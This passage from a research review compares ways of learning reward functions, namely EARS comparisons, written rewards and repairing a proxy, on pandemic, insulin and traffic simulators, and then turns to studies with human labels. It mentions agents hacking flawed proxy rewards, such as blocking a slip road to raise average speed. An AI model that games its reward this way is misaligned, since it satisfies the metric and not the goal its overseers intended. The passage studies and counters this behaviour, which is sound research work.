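| Insulin 2: cost of insulin and emergencies | 0.84 | 0.95 |
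| Traffic 1: speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic 2: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On the first insulin objective, the written reward ordered about 60 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 92 per cent for the reward learned from comparisons. On the first pandemic objective, the written reward did slightly worse than guessing. A detailed description of that objective brought no improvement over having no description, which scored −0.08, and a detailed description of the first insulin objective raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.21. For the simple goal of maximising average speed, a description was enough for Gemini 3 to write a perfect reward.

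A precise description can fail, possibly because it leaves out details of the formula. In the first pandemic objective, tightening the rules when nobody is infected incurs a penalty of 10, equal to the penalty for 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. This penalty disappears once 0.5 per cent of the population has been affected. The description gave the relative weights correctly but specified the condition only as a "negligible or very low" infection rate, so Gemini 3 had to guess the threshold for what may be the most important term. Similarly, the insulin description specified a non-linear measure of risk without giving the formula.

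Comparisons did not solve the pandemic problem either. EARS scored 0.32 on that objective with labels from Gemini 3 and 0.73 with labels from the true reward. Features of this kind could therefore express most of the objective, and much of the shortfall with Gemini 3's labels probably came from how it weighed the trade-offs.

The researchers repeated the test with less exact descriptions, like those a careful person might write, again produced by a language model. The results for the first insulin objective were much the same, at 0.27 for the written reward and 0.85 for comparisons. The exception was the first traffic objective, where the written reward scored 0.27 and EARS −0.03. Neither method did well on this objective with any description. One possible reason is that the true reward gives a crash 0 but can give slow, jerky driving less than 0, so a labeller with common sense would disagree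 with it by ranking the crash last.

All tests that score a labeller against a true reward share a limit. The true reward must already be written as a formula, and any judgement beyond that formula counts as an error. On the second insulin objective, a labeller that based its labels on the patient's long-term health as well as the bill would have scored lower.

Scores fell sharply when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the first stage and used the simulators' raw variables instead of features. On the two pandemic objectives, scores fell from 0.73 and 0.94 to −0.42 and −0.05. On insulin, they fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The method wasted its questions on the many irrelevant variables among the raw ones, which number 312 in the pandemic simulator.

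The labels in this comparison came from the true reward, with random errors added. But the true reward can score only real runs, so the researchers fitted a stand-in that could score imagined ones. They fitted it to the same 500 runs they later used to compute TAC, which probably made the TAC scores somewhat too high. The results in the table, which use labels from Gemini 3, don't have this problem.

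When the labels came from the true reward, EARS also needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real runs. One of those methods was at a disadvantage because its network received every feature at every step as a single long input, and an insulin run lasts 5,760 steps.

Nobody trained an agent on any of the EARS rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation. The 500 test runs came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so they contain few of the tricks an agent would find by training on the learned reward. The learned reward could still score an unforeseen behaviour highest, such as parking on the slip road, despite a TAC of 0.84 on these runs.

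### Repairing a proxy with a few comparisons

Two of the same researchers had earlier taken nearly the opposite approach. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written proxy, trains an agent on it and learns from what goes wrong. It assumes that a proxy is usually right about most situations and too generous about a few, so it learns only a correction g:

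repaired reward = proxy reward + g

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a labeller compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system. Suppose the proxy reward is average speed, and it gives 10 to a run in which a car blocks the slip road and 6 to ordinary driving, but the labeller prefers ordinary driving. A correction could add more than 4 to the ordinary run or subtract more than 4 from the blocked one, and the comparison alone doesn't determine which.

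To settle this, the loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. One penalises any correction to pairs that the proxy had already ordered correctly. The other penalises changing the preferred run's reward in pairs that the proxy got wrong. The correction with the smallest penalty is therefore to lower the reward for the blocked slip road and change nothing else. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy's reward was too low somewhere rather than too high.

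On Pan and colleagues' simulations, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. Its reference policy doesn't have to be good, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' method depends on the quality of its base policy.

Repair finds exploits that EARS can't detect, because it trains an agent on the flawed reward and compares that agent's behaviour. However, it needs a new training run for every round and a safe place to run an agent that may misbehave. All the labels in these experiments came from the true reward, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the results don't show whether a language model would recognise the blocked slip road as a problem, which would require detecting the one car that never arrives.

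### Labels from people

People supplied the judgements in only a few of these studies. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a spacecraft landing on the moon. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then tried to adjust the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. All of them saw each clip's total reward, and six also saw TAC. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny, but the score evidently helped even practitioners, though they still adjusted the weights more than 40 times on average.

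Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, used a language model to interpret people's judgements without adding its own. Twenty-six participants watched an agent move through a grid and typed comments such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet". They knew the right path, which the language model could not have predicted. The language model received each comment, the agent's path and a list of landmarks, and worked out which squares the person was calling good or bad. A reward model then learned from those squares.

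After four rounds, agents whose commentators had been told how to phrase their comments strayed from the path less than agents trained on people's comparisons. In the early rounds, they even did better than agents that received the true reward for every square they visited, because a comment can refer to a square the agent has never visited.
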